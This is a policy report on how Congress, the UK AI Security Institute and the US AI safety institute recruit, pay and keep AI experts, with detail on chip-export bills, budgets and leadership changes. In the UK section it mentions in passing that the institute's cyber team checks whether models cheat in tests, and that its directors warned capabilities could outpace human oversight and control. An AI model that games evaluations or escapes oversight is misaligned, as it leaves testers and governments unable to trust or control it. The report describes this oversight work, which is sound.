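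The Senate's main AI effort in 2023 was the AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer worked on with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the other three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, according to a Politico investigation summarised in Feedbagel's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. These were excellent placements for learning how the Senate was approaching AI. But the forums were closed, and there is little public evidence of whether the fellows suggested witnesses, wrote questions or only took notes.

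The Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation, also had a Horizon fellow in 2023. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's call for its 2026 cohort listed the committee among the places where former fellows had taken full-time jobs. It didn't name the person hired, who was probably the 2023 fellow. The committee has hosted TechCongress fellows too. A profile from SIIA, a software industry association, describes one whose portfolio included research funding, international standards and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent agency of the US institute.

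Several fellows from 2025 are easier to track because TechCongress published their new job titles. Ilona Bodnar worked on cybersecurity for the Democratic minority on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, which then hired her as a technical policy adviser on AI, quantum computing and other emerging technologies. Dhruv Kathuria stayed with Representative Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, as a legislative assistant. His fellowship focused on technology, including privacy, self-driving cars and AI in health care. As a staff member he also covers labour, trade and manufacturing, so an office that hires a technology specialist may not have that person working on technology full time.

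Connor Sandagata worked on AI and science policy for Senator Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, during his TechCongress fellowship. He then became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, covering AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Lummis had hosted a different fellow in 2025, and Rounds took a new one in 2026. If the programme counted only fellows hired by their host offices, it would miss Sandagata, even though he does the kind of work the fellowship was preparing him for.

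Fellows do not necessarily contribute much to the bills their offices produce. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models. Trahan was hosting a TechCongress fellow at the time, but TechCongress lists his subject as consumer protection, especially privacy, so there is no good reason to assume he had much to do with the draft.

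### The GAIN AI Act and the problem of credit

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, provides a stronger case. His office hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which dealt with advanced chip exports. Export controls are a favourite policy of many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Horizon's early funding came from donors close to that movement. The Washington Examiner drew attention to the connection.

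The bill would have required chipmakers to give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips before getting a licence to sell them to China or certain other countries. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* explains that chipmakers could still export chips that no American buyer wanted, but would have to show that they weren't giving foreign customers better prices. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025) describes another provision, which would have required chipmakers to have no backlog of American orders.

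While the fellow worked in Banks's office, the office worked with that of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters raising concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China. The bill came later, and Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows work on. The article does not establish which issues the fellow handled, or whether the fellow was still in the office when Banks's staff wrote the bill.

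We can only infer whether the fellow worked on the bill. It's quite plausible, since a Senate office with a technology expert would naturally ask that person about chips. An expert could have made a real difference to details such as the performance thresholds that determine which chips the bill covers. A press office's silence is weak evidence either way, because Senate offices often decline to discuss who drafted what, and many ignore reporters' questions.

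Banks had plenty of other reasons to introduce such a bill. He was already one of the leading China hawks in Congress, and President Trump had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China after first planning to block it. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included the text in his package of amendments to the annual defence bill (Akin Gump, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, 2025). Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, backed the measure (Mintz, *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*, 2025), and advocacy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation publicly supported it. With this much support, something like the GAIN AI Act would probably have appeared even if Banks had never hosted a fellow.

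The question of who wrote the bill was also politically useful to its opponents. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* reports that Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion a year from selling AI chips to China and presented the proposal as the work of AI "doomers". Banks called it an "America First amendment". The claim that a nonprofit's fellow wrote the bill would have supported Nvidia's argument, which is a reason to want better evidence before repeating it.

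That evidence is hard to get. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), which a fellow's supervisor files, covers hours, dates, pay and sponsor, but not the bills the fellow worked on. POGO could link two earlier fellows to an energy bill in 2016 because Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had thanked both by name. One received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society while he worked on the bill, which POGO thought would probably have benefited the society's members. He had also written about the work on the society's blog. The society said it kept at arm's length from its fellows and complied with the ethics rules. Nothing comparable has emerged from Banks's office.

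In October 2025 the Senate passed its defence bill by 77 votes to 20 with the text of the GAIN bill included, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version did not include it. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, lobbied against the GAIN bill, as did Nvidia and the semiconductor industry's trade association. Microsoft supported it. In early December negotiators left it out of the final defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the omission as a big victory for Nvidia. A stand-alone version was still pending in March 2026.

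Some of GAIN's ideas seem to have survived in the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the rule incorporated GAIN's core principles, though Banks has an obvious interest in that reading. In spring 2026 he introduced a successor to GAIN, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months and set conditions on licences for less advanced ones. Warren and four other senators from both parties co-sponsored it, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

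By July 2026 OVERWATCH was in the Senate's next defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the measures needed to join the final package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress still had to release the package and vote on it.

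If OVERWATCH becomes law, its connection to the fellow in Banks's office will be very weak, though Horizon's supporters and critics may both be inclined to trace it back to him or her. The new bill works differently from GAIN, has six sponsors and follows more than a year of argument among senators, companies and the White House. Even proof of the fellow's influence would not show that the influence was good. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), for instance, argues that GAIN would have sped up China's AI ambitions and stopped American chipmakers from getting fair market prices.

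### Training the staff Congress already has

Congress could also teach the aides it already employs about AI. They have their member's trust and know the office and how a bill moves. Hammond says congressional staff increasingly come to him for help because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no further direction.

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI, runs a boot camp for congressional staff every year. The 2026 edition lasted three days in August. According to its programme, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), staff heard from academics and industry speakers about chips, data, safety, energy, national security and AI agents, and visited a robotics centre and a particle accelerator laboratory. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke at the keynote dinner, a month after Banks had got new restrictions on Nvidia's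 exports into the Senate defence bill. Few other people with a stake in that bill got such an audience, although Huang knows a great deal about chips and staff can allow for his interests.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, offers a longer and more openly opinionated course. Its second annual fellowship for congressional staff ran on six Thursday evenings in June and July 2026. Despite the name, participants keep their jobs and attend for two hours a week. They discuss AI regulation, cybersecurity, elections, energy and health through what R Street's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* calls a "market-oriented lens". FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship similarly trains people who already work in Congress or the administration. FAI also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network for more senior policymakers, which includes trips to San Francisco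 to hear from AI companies.

These courses probably reach more offices per dollar than a year-long fellowship. They can teach an aide which questions to ask and when to distrust a lobbyist's answer. But R Street's course lasts 12 hours at most, which is too little to teach an aide to judge whether a proposed test for dangerous capabilities would work. An office needs an expert on staff, or one it can call, for that. The organisers also choose the speakers and the framing, so an externally funded course raises a milder version of the concern about externally funded fellows.

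### Hiring experts permanently

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks Congress should employ more experts. He told Transformer in 2026 that privately funded fellowships were broadly positive, especially if they persuaded technical people to stay in government, but that they also exposed a weakness. Congress has the constitutional authority to set the size and budget of its support agencies, he said, so he saw no reason for it to rely on the technology industry for "brain power". He thinks Congress lacks a broker who can tell legislators what they are not hearing from everybody else.

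The best-known proposal is to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Kosar and Zach Graves, now at FAI, proposed a version of this in 2018. Graves thinks a new office would have to work differently, because committees have less power than they did when the original closed in 1995. Congress could also expand the technology team at the Government Accountability Office, pay for more committee staff, or create an office of specialists in regulation and cost-benefit analysis.

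Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, going by figures in Transformer, and a revived office might cost about twice that each year. Not all of the lobbying money went on AI, but much of what the companies tell Congress about AI is meant to advance a policy position, and they will keep lobbying every year whether or not Congress has anyone to check their claims. Germany kept its equivalent of the old office and published a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out, which suggests that a permanent body need not be as slow as critics of the American one remember.

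TechCongress placements support Kosar's argument. Five of the 15 hosts in 2026 had also hosted a TechCongress fellow in 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had both of its fellows work on export controls, and the House committee on China assigned its fellow each year to AI and semiconductors. An office that needs the same expertise two years in a row seems to have a permanent job, which a new person has to learn every January. The obvious remedy is for the office to create and fund the post itself.

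Fellows would still be useful alongside permanent advisers. Kosar accepts that a support agency would not attract people at the cutting edge of AI, and someone who left an AI laboratory last year knows things that a committee adviser of ten years does not. A sensible committee might want both a fellow and a permanent adviser who remembers why the last bill failed. The Senate Homeland Security Committee has taken a step towards having permanent expertise by hiring Bodnar.

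## How the UK AI Security Institute recruits and keeps its staff

The UK institute hires most of its AI specialists directly as civil servants, so it doesn't need a charity to pay them and can keep them for longer than a one-year fellowship. But AI companies want the same people, so the government has relaxed its standard pay scale and the rule that civil service jobs are normally filled through open competition.

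### Staff and budget

The institute started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had to look outside government for most of its technical team. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the institute until July 2026. By then the institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to the *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

The figure of "more than 100" leaves out the institute's policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total staff is larger. The figure is also imprecise, since it could mean 105 people or 150. The AI Security Institute was already using it in June and repeated it in July, when it described itself on its website as "scaling quickly", so it is a poor guide to whether the team is still growing.

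In June 2026 the institute said its funding was £66 million a year. DSIT's accounts show £240 million set aside for it over the four financial years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. The lower figure does not necessarily mean a cut, because the two may cover different costs. The same settlement gives five times as much to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. The institute also has priority access to government computing worth more than £1.5 billion and can award more than £15 million in research grants.

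The institute may get more money. The November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives no separate figure for the institute.

### Hiring without an open competition

Departments fill most civil service jobs through fair and open competition, advertising each post and choosing the best candidate on merit. The rule exists to prevent patronage, but it works badly for hiring from a small group of researchers who are in high demand. These researchers are used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute took this problem to the Commission, which regulates civil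 service appointments, in 2024.

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment is part of a government employment initiative. DSIT relied on the first ground, arguing that the team had to start quickly on an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

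The Commission then tried a new arrangement called "class approvals", which let the institute recruit a small number of people so long as each hire fell into the approved class. It set limits on the type of role and on how the institute assessed candidates, who had to go through technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported on how it used the approvals, and the Commission checked that it was keeping to the conditions.

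As the institute's reporting improved, the Commission expanded the pilot and allowed DSIT more exceptions, an approach it calls "earned autonomy". It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations, but in its account of the pilot it does not name them or say how many exceptions DSIT is allowed. Without that number, outsiders can't work out what share of the institute's staff were hired through an exception.

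The public safeguards against favouritism are limited. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above, but almost all of the institute's researchers must be well below that level. The check on their appointments is the Commission's private monitoring. Frontier AI safety is a small field in which many people already know each other, so an employer that skips open competition could easily end up hiring through personal connections. However, charm is less help in a coding test than in a conventional civil service interview.

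The AI Security Institute has a fairly demanding selection process. According to its careers page, applicants for technical roles send a CV and a short written statement, complete one or two skills assessments, and then have two to four interviews, including a conversation with the institute's leadership. Few people could complete this process in a week, even without an open competition. Applicants for other roles also have two to four interviews, but they don't have to use the rigid answer formats common in the civil service.

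The AI Security Institute still advertises jobs publicly. In October 2026 it listed eight openings, at least four of which were "expressions of interest", which let people put their names forward before a suitable post existed. A ready list of candidates would be especially useful to the institute because it can sometimes appoint without a competition.

### Pay

Technical staff receive a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which is ordinary pay with a civil service name. Most offers total between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The table gives the pay scale from *Expression of Interest*, the AI Security Institute's November 2026 advert for its cyber team.

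| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance makes up nearly half of the total. The institute keeps these roles outside the pay framework for government digital and data staff, arguing that they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

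Total pay at the AI Security Institute has not risen with civil service pay. An advert from earlier in 2026 offered base salaries about 2.5% lower, exactly offset by higher allowances, so the totals were the same. New recruits gain only through the pension. The government contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance, so the change is worth a few hundred pounds a year. The full contribution is generous, at about £22,000 a year for someone at the top level.

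The institute still pays less than AI companies do, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count its success in drawing top technical talent into government among its main achievements. Mahmood's median of more than $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry is for the American market, so it probably overstates the pay a London researcher gives up. Even so, the institute's top salary is less than half that amount.

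The institute could afford to narrow the pay gap. Paying 100 people £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of its annual funding, although the rest has to cover computing, grants and other staff. Politics is probably the stronger constraint, because ministers would have to defend paying a researcher far more than their own salaries.

The institute has to attract people with something other than money. It offers work on models that companies have not yet released, plenty of computing power, permission to publish, and the freedom to do research without having to ship a product. Access to unreleased models is probably the strongest attraction, because a university can't match it, but the institute has the least control over it, since the companies decide whether to grant it.

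### Visas, vetting and length of stay

For technical roles, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Someone barred from most US federal agency jobs for not being an American citizen can therefore test models for the British government. Its other roles follow the usual civil service nationality rules, which also admit people with indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

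Every recruit must pass a criminal record check and a basic personnel check before starting, and the cyber team strongly prefers candidates eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check. The Counter Terrorist Check and the next level up, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, which is for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten years.

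These residence rules partly offset the advantage of the open visa policy. A researcher who moves from San Francisco can start on work that needs no clearance, such as designing a new test, but may have to wait two years to see intelligence about how criminals or hostile states are using AI. By then, the models they came to test will be out of date.

The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get highly specialist skills "for a fixed period". Someone who joins through one may therefore have to win an open competition later to stay. The institute also borrows staff from other employers on secondment and takes people on consulting contracts. Such arrangements make it easier to persuade a specialist to come for a year or two. They also mean that some people are expected to leave, so high turnover would not by itself mean that staff were unhappy.

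### Who has led the institute, and who has moved on

As of June 2026, the institute's leaders came from the places where it most wanted to recruit. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was the chair, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sat on the advisory board.

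Much of that team had changed by the end of November, when two new directors signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

| Post | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | Leung stepped back at the end of September |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | The institute lists Irving as its former chief scientist |
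| Research director | Chris Summerfield | The institute invited expressions of interest in October |

That is a lot of change in under six months, but some of it has innocent explanations. An interim director is meant to be temporary. Leung cited personal circumstances and stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving may have given up his title without leaving, and the institute could be looking for a second research director. The institute also lists Yarin Gal, an earlier research director, among its former leaders.

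Changes among four leaders are little guide to retention among the other hundred or so technical staff. It would be more useful to know what share of the researchers hired in 2023 and 2024 still work there, and what jobs the others took. The public still benefits from a researcher's knowledge of testing if they move to another part of government. If they join an AI company, the government loses that knowledge, though the company may become safer. Leung has done neither, and combines her remaining government roles with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

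### Sharing a labour market with the companies

The institute recruits from companies whose models it tests, and many of its staff could earn more at those companies. A researcher who hopes to work at Google DeepMind has a reason to judge its models leniently. Someone who used to work there may also share its assumptions about which risks are serious, and this would be harder to detect than a simple conflict of interest.

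The companies have a second source of leverage. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make them hand over a model, so it depends on their goodwill. The institute also collaborates with them on research and has expanded its agreement with Google DeepMind. A tester who upset a company could damage their prospects and the institute's access.

The best argument for hiring people with ties to the AI companies is that the government can't find staff with experience of frontier models anywhere else. If it refused to hire them, it would have to test those models with staff who had never worked on one, and the companies could mislead them more easily. Unlike an ordinary regulator, the institute also can't fine a company or block a release, so a company has less to gain by winning it over. A company would still benefit from the publicity of a reassuring statement from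 a respected government body.

The institute's recent public warnings suggest that it isn't trying to please the industry. Its November 2026 letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because warning about the whole industry takes less courage than telling one company, a week before a launch, that its model is unsafe. Much of what happens in those conversations is private.

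Companies can also limit what outside testers publish. When Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the same exchange, Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how they manage risk. The experts would see much more of the companies' work, but they would also be in daily contact with potential employers. Any such scheme would therefore need clear rules on what they could publish and where they could work next.

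### What the staff have made possible

By mid-2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, some of them before release. Its cyber team tested one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026. The team measures models' hacking ability with puzzles and with "cyber ranges", which are realistic copies of computer networks. It also checks whether models cheat in the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute's pre-release testing found dozens of vulnerabilities. In 2023 a government could not have bought this work ready-made, and few civil servants could have done it.

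The institute's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined several years of such tests. According to a summary by the technology news site DIGIT, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The summary also said that in 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, one that could require up to ten years of human experience, and that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

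The trend in the 2025 report has proved more useful than the individual scores, which soon went out of date. By November 2026 the institute was telling job applicants that frontier models could work through multi-step network intrusions and find and exploit software vulnerabilities, abilities that a careful reader of the report could have expected.

In 2026 the institute also measured how far "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. For ministers, this means that if a closed model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, the government has perhaps half a year to prepare before a similar model is free to download and can't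 be withdrawn.

The institute's software has spread further than its staff. Several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free toolkit for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry's standard tool if the government keeps funding it.

All of the institute's pre-release work depends on access to new models. It lost that access in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The interruption was too short to do much damage, but it showed that a foreign government could leave some of Britain's best-paid technical civil servants without the models they were hired to test.

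### The link to the prime minister

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She could therefore explain the results of the tests she oversaw directly to the prime minister, rather than through several layers of officials who might not have understood them. The institute's job adverts promised applicants the chance to work with the prime minister's adviser.

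The arrangement had drawbacks, because it depended on one person and gave her a very wide brief. When she stepped back, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her both for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, which are meant to attract data centres and investment. One adviser had to weigh the dangers of AI against the government's hopes of making money from it. Perhaps somebody close to the prime minister should do that, but it is a different job from running a technical team.

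Leung is now the institute's vice-chair and also advises part of the centre of government on security. Downing Street was still looking for a new AI adviser in late October, according to a Guardian report relayed by EconoTimes in *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). The new adviser will cover AI's effects on employment and its use in public services as well as frontier AI, and so may have less time for the institute than Leung did.

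Days after becoming prime minister in July 2026, Burnham abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced a new AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall AI strategy. This taskforce, which Leung advises, is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott, a director general, leads it day to day, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

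Reorganisations like this delay work. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes a consultant who had given up on getting any work done with the government before September or October. Responsibility for AI is also more scattered now, with the business department in charge of AI adoption in the economy and the culture department running the government's AI incubator. The institute probably fared better than most of DSIT because it ended up closer to the prime minister.

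The November letter was an early test of whether that closeness would survive Leung's departure. De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham received the letter on 29 November, quoted it to MPs the next day and published it that afternoon. He also proposed four principles for an international agreement, starting with human control of AI, and said the intervention had come partly from the institute.

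The letter was one of several influences on Burnham. He had also been talking to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and to other political leaders, and AI-assisted cyberattacks on British organisations had jumped that month. Still, technical officials rarely get a warning to the head of government and see him act on it in public within a day. No fellow in a congressional office has had an effect nearly as easy to document.

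Burnham's response also gave the institute more work. The institute must publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and he has offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation. Two weeks earlier, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned the institute not to overstretch its technical staff, whom they called its most critical asset. The new Budget money may pay for more technical staff, but recruits will still have to accept salaries well below what an AI company would offer.

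## How the US AI safety institute was staffed, cut and reorganised

The US institute needs people with the same scarce skills as its British counterpart, but it hires most of them under ordinary federal rules, so every change in federal hiring since 2023 has affected it. The Biden administration created faster ways to hire AI specialists into government. The Trump administration dismissed many recent recruits in early 2025, then began recruiting technologists again later that year.

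### The talent surge

The hiring drive that President Biden ordered in October 2023 relied heavily on direct-hire authority, which OPM can grant when there is a "severe shortage of candidates" or a "critical hiring need". At the end of December 2023, OPM granted it across the government for IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and "management and program analysts" who work on AI. Only the analysts come close to policy work, and an analyst might well spend most of the year on other tasks, such as keeping an inventory of the agency's software. Mahmood cites two posts as examples of this kind of hiring, a "senior cyber offense specialist" and an "AI standards architect".

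Agencies could also make "excepted service" appointments, which are exempt from most of the competitive hiring rules and let an agency approach particular people. They could pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, as long as total pay stayed under the federal cap.

By July 2024 the White House had counted more than 200 new recruits, up from about 150 that spring. The best-known programmes in the surge, such as the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, which aimed to hire 50 people, were mostly for staff who could build, buy or check AI systems for their own agency. Probably only a small minority of the 200 took policy posts, and probably even fewer could test a frontier model.

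### The dismissals of early 2025

New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually of one or two years, during which they have few rights to appeal a dismissal. In February 2025 the Trump administration used this to shrink the workforce quickly. It dismissed more than 24,000 probationary staff across all occupations, according to the government's court filings. In March judges ordered agencies to reinstate many of them, but higher courts paused those orders in April.

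There is no official count of the AI specialists among them, but the talent surge had begun only about 15 months earlier, so its recruits were highly vulnerable to dismissal. Mahmood complains that legal protections for long-serving officials make agencies afraid to hire. In 2025, those protections also made the newest staff the easiest to remove, whatever their skills. The General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house software consultancy, on 1 March.

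In February 2025, press reports said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, was preparing to dismiss about 500 people. The institute was barely a year old, and nearly everyone it had recruited from outside was new to government. NIST's later figures suggest a smaller but still substantial cut. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 2,675 positions in its main research account in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a fall of about 8%. The part of that account covering AI, quantum science and biotechnology fell by less, from 385 positions to 373. These figures count the jobs the budget allows for, whether or not anyone fills them, so they can't show how many experienced people left.

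### Tech Force

Ten months after the dismissals, the administration announced the US Tech Force, which is meant to bring in technologists in cohorts of 1,000. OPM recruits them centrally, and most large agencies are supposed to get a team of 30 to 40, led by managers from the private sector. The program had hired roughly 200 people by June 2026.

Tech Force does little for AI policy. A recruit could end up testing models, but the programme emphasises software and cybersecurity, so he or she is much more likely to modernise a payment system. Nor does it restore the knowledge lost in the dismissals. If an engineer had spent a year learning how one department buys AI, even an able new recruit will need another year to learn the same things.

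Mahmood wants Congress to give Tech Force $50 million, enough to cover a third of each fellow's salary, which implies average pay of about $150,000. He also proposes a "Tech Force Reserve", starting at the Pentagon, whose members would serve up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. This could work well for a software project but would be awkward at the US institute, where reservists might test models made by their own employer or its closest rival.

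### The first leaders

In February 2024 the Commerce Department named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in the Biden White House, as the institute's first director. Elham Tabassi, who had led much of NIST's earlier work on AI risk, became chief technology officer. In April Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced that Paul Christiano would be head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models.

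Christiano was about as strong a technical hire as any government had made. At OpenAI, he had led a team working to make models do what people intend, and he had helped develop the technique that made chatbots usable, which trains models on human ratings. He then founded a nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR, one of the best-known independent testers of AI models.

VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. Speaking anonymously, they said they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and complained that he was getting the job without the usual process. No wave of resignations became public.

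The complaint about his beliefs was a weak objection to someone who would run tests, because other people can repeat a test and check the result. His views could still influence which dangers the institute chose to test for, though. The complaint about process is harder to dismiss, because scientists at an agency that prides itself on neutral procedure will notice when a politically important appointment seems to bypass it. Still, a government that wants to hire one of a few dozen qualified people in the world has good reason to skip a slow competition, and the British institute got formal permission to do so.

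### A new name and new instructions

Kelly left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The administration's delegation to an international AI summit in Paris that February included no one from the institute. In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

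The practical effect was smaller than the speech suggested, because the institute had never had the power to limit anybody. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming more than cosmetic, and the institute's instructions did change. Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House then gave the institute 17 tasks, including judging Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

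Much of the technical work continued. The institute still tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies, measuring whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. A specialist who joined in 2024 to test for those dangers could have done much the same job in 2026, unlike someone who had joined to work on discrimination or disinformation.

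### How many people, and how much money

The budget lists no separate headcount for the institute. The nearest official figure covers all of NIST's AI work, which has 93 positions in 2026, equivalent to 82 full-time staff. That figure includes both the institute and a much older laboratory that studies how to measure AI systems. Funding gives another rough guide to the institute's size. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits, $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing or other expenses. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff.

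The institute's 2026 budget is variously given as $10 million and $55 million, but the larger figure covers all of NIST's AI research and measurement work. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that Congress issued to explain its spending act. Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for that work and "up to" $10 million for expanding it through the institute. The $10 million is part of the $55 million, since separate sums would total at least $65 million and NIST's own table shows only $56 million for AI.

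The $55 million is a minimum ("no less than") and the $10 million is a maximum ("up to"), so NIST could spend less than $10 million on the institute without defying Congress. Such statements don't always bind an agency, but the act says this one has the same effect on how funds are allocated as a formal conference report (Congressional Record, 2026).

| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
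| At least $55 million | All AI work at NIST, 2026 | Set by Congress |
| $56 million | All AI work at NIST, 2026 | NIST's budget figure |
| Up to $10 million | The US institute, 2026 | Set by Congress |
| $73 million | All AI work at NIST, 2027 | Requested by the administration |
| $27 million | The US institute, 2027 | Requested by the administration |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. This is consistent with the British government's figure of £60 million to £66 million a year for its institute, so the comparison with Britain holds.

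The administration's request for the 2027 financial year would raise the institute's budget sharply, to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. The request includes 34 new AI positions at NIST, though NIST expects them to provide only 25 full-time years of work in 2027, presumably because hiring takes time.

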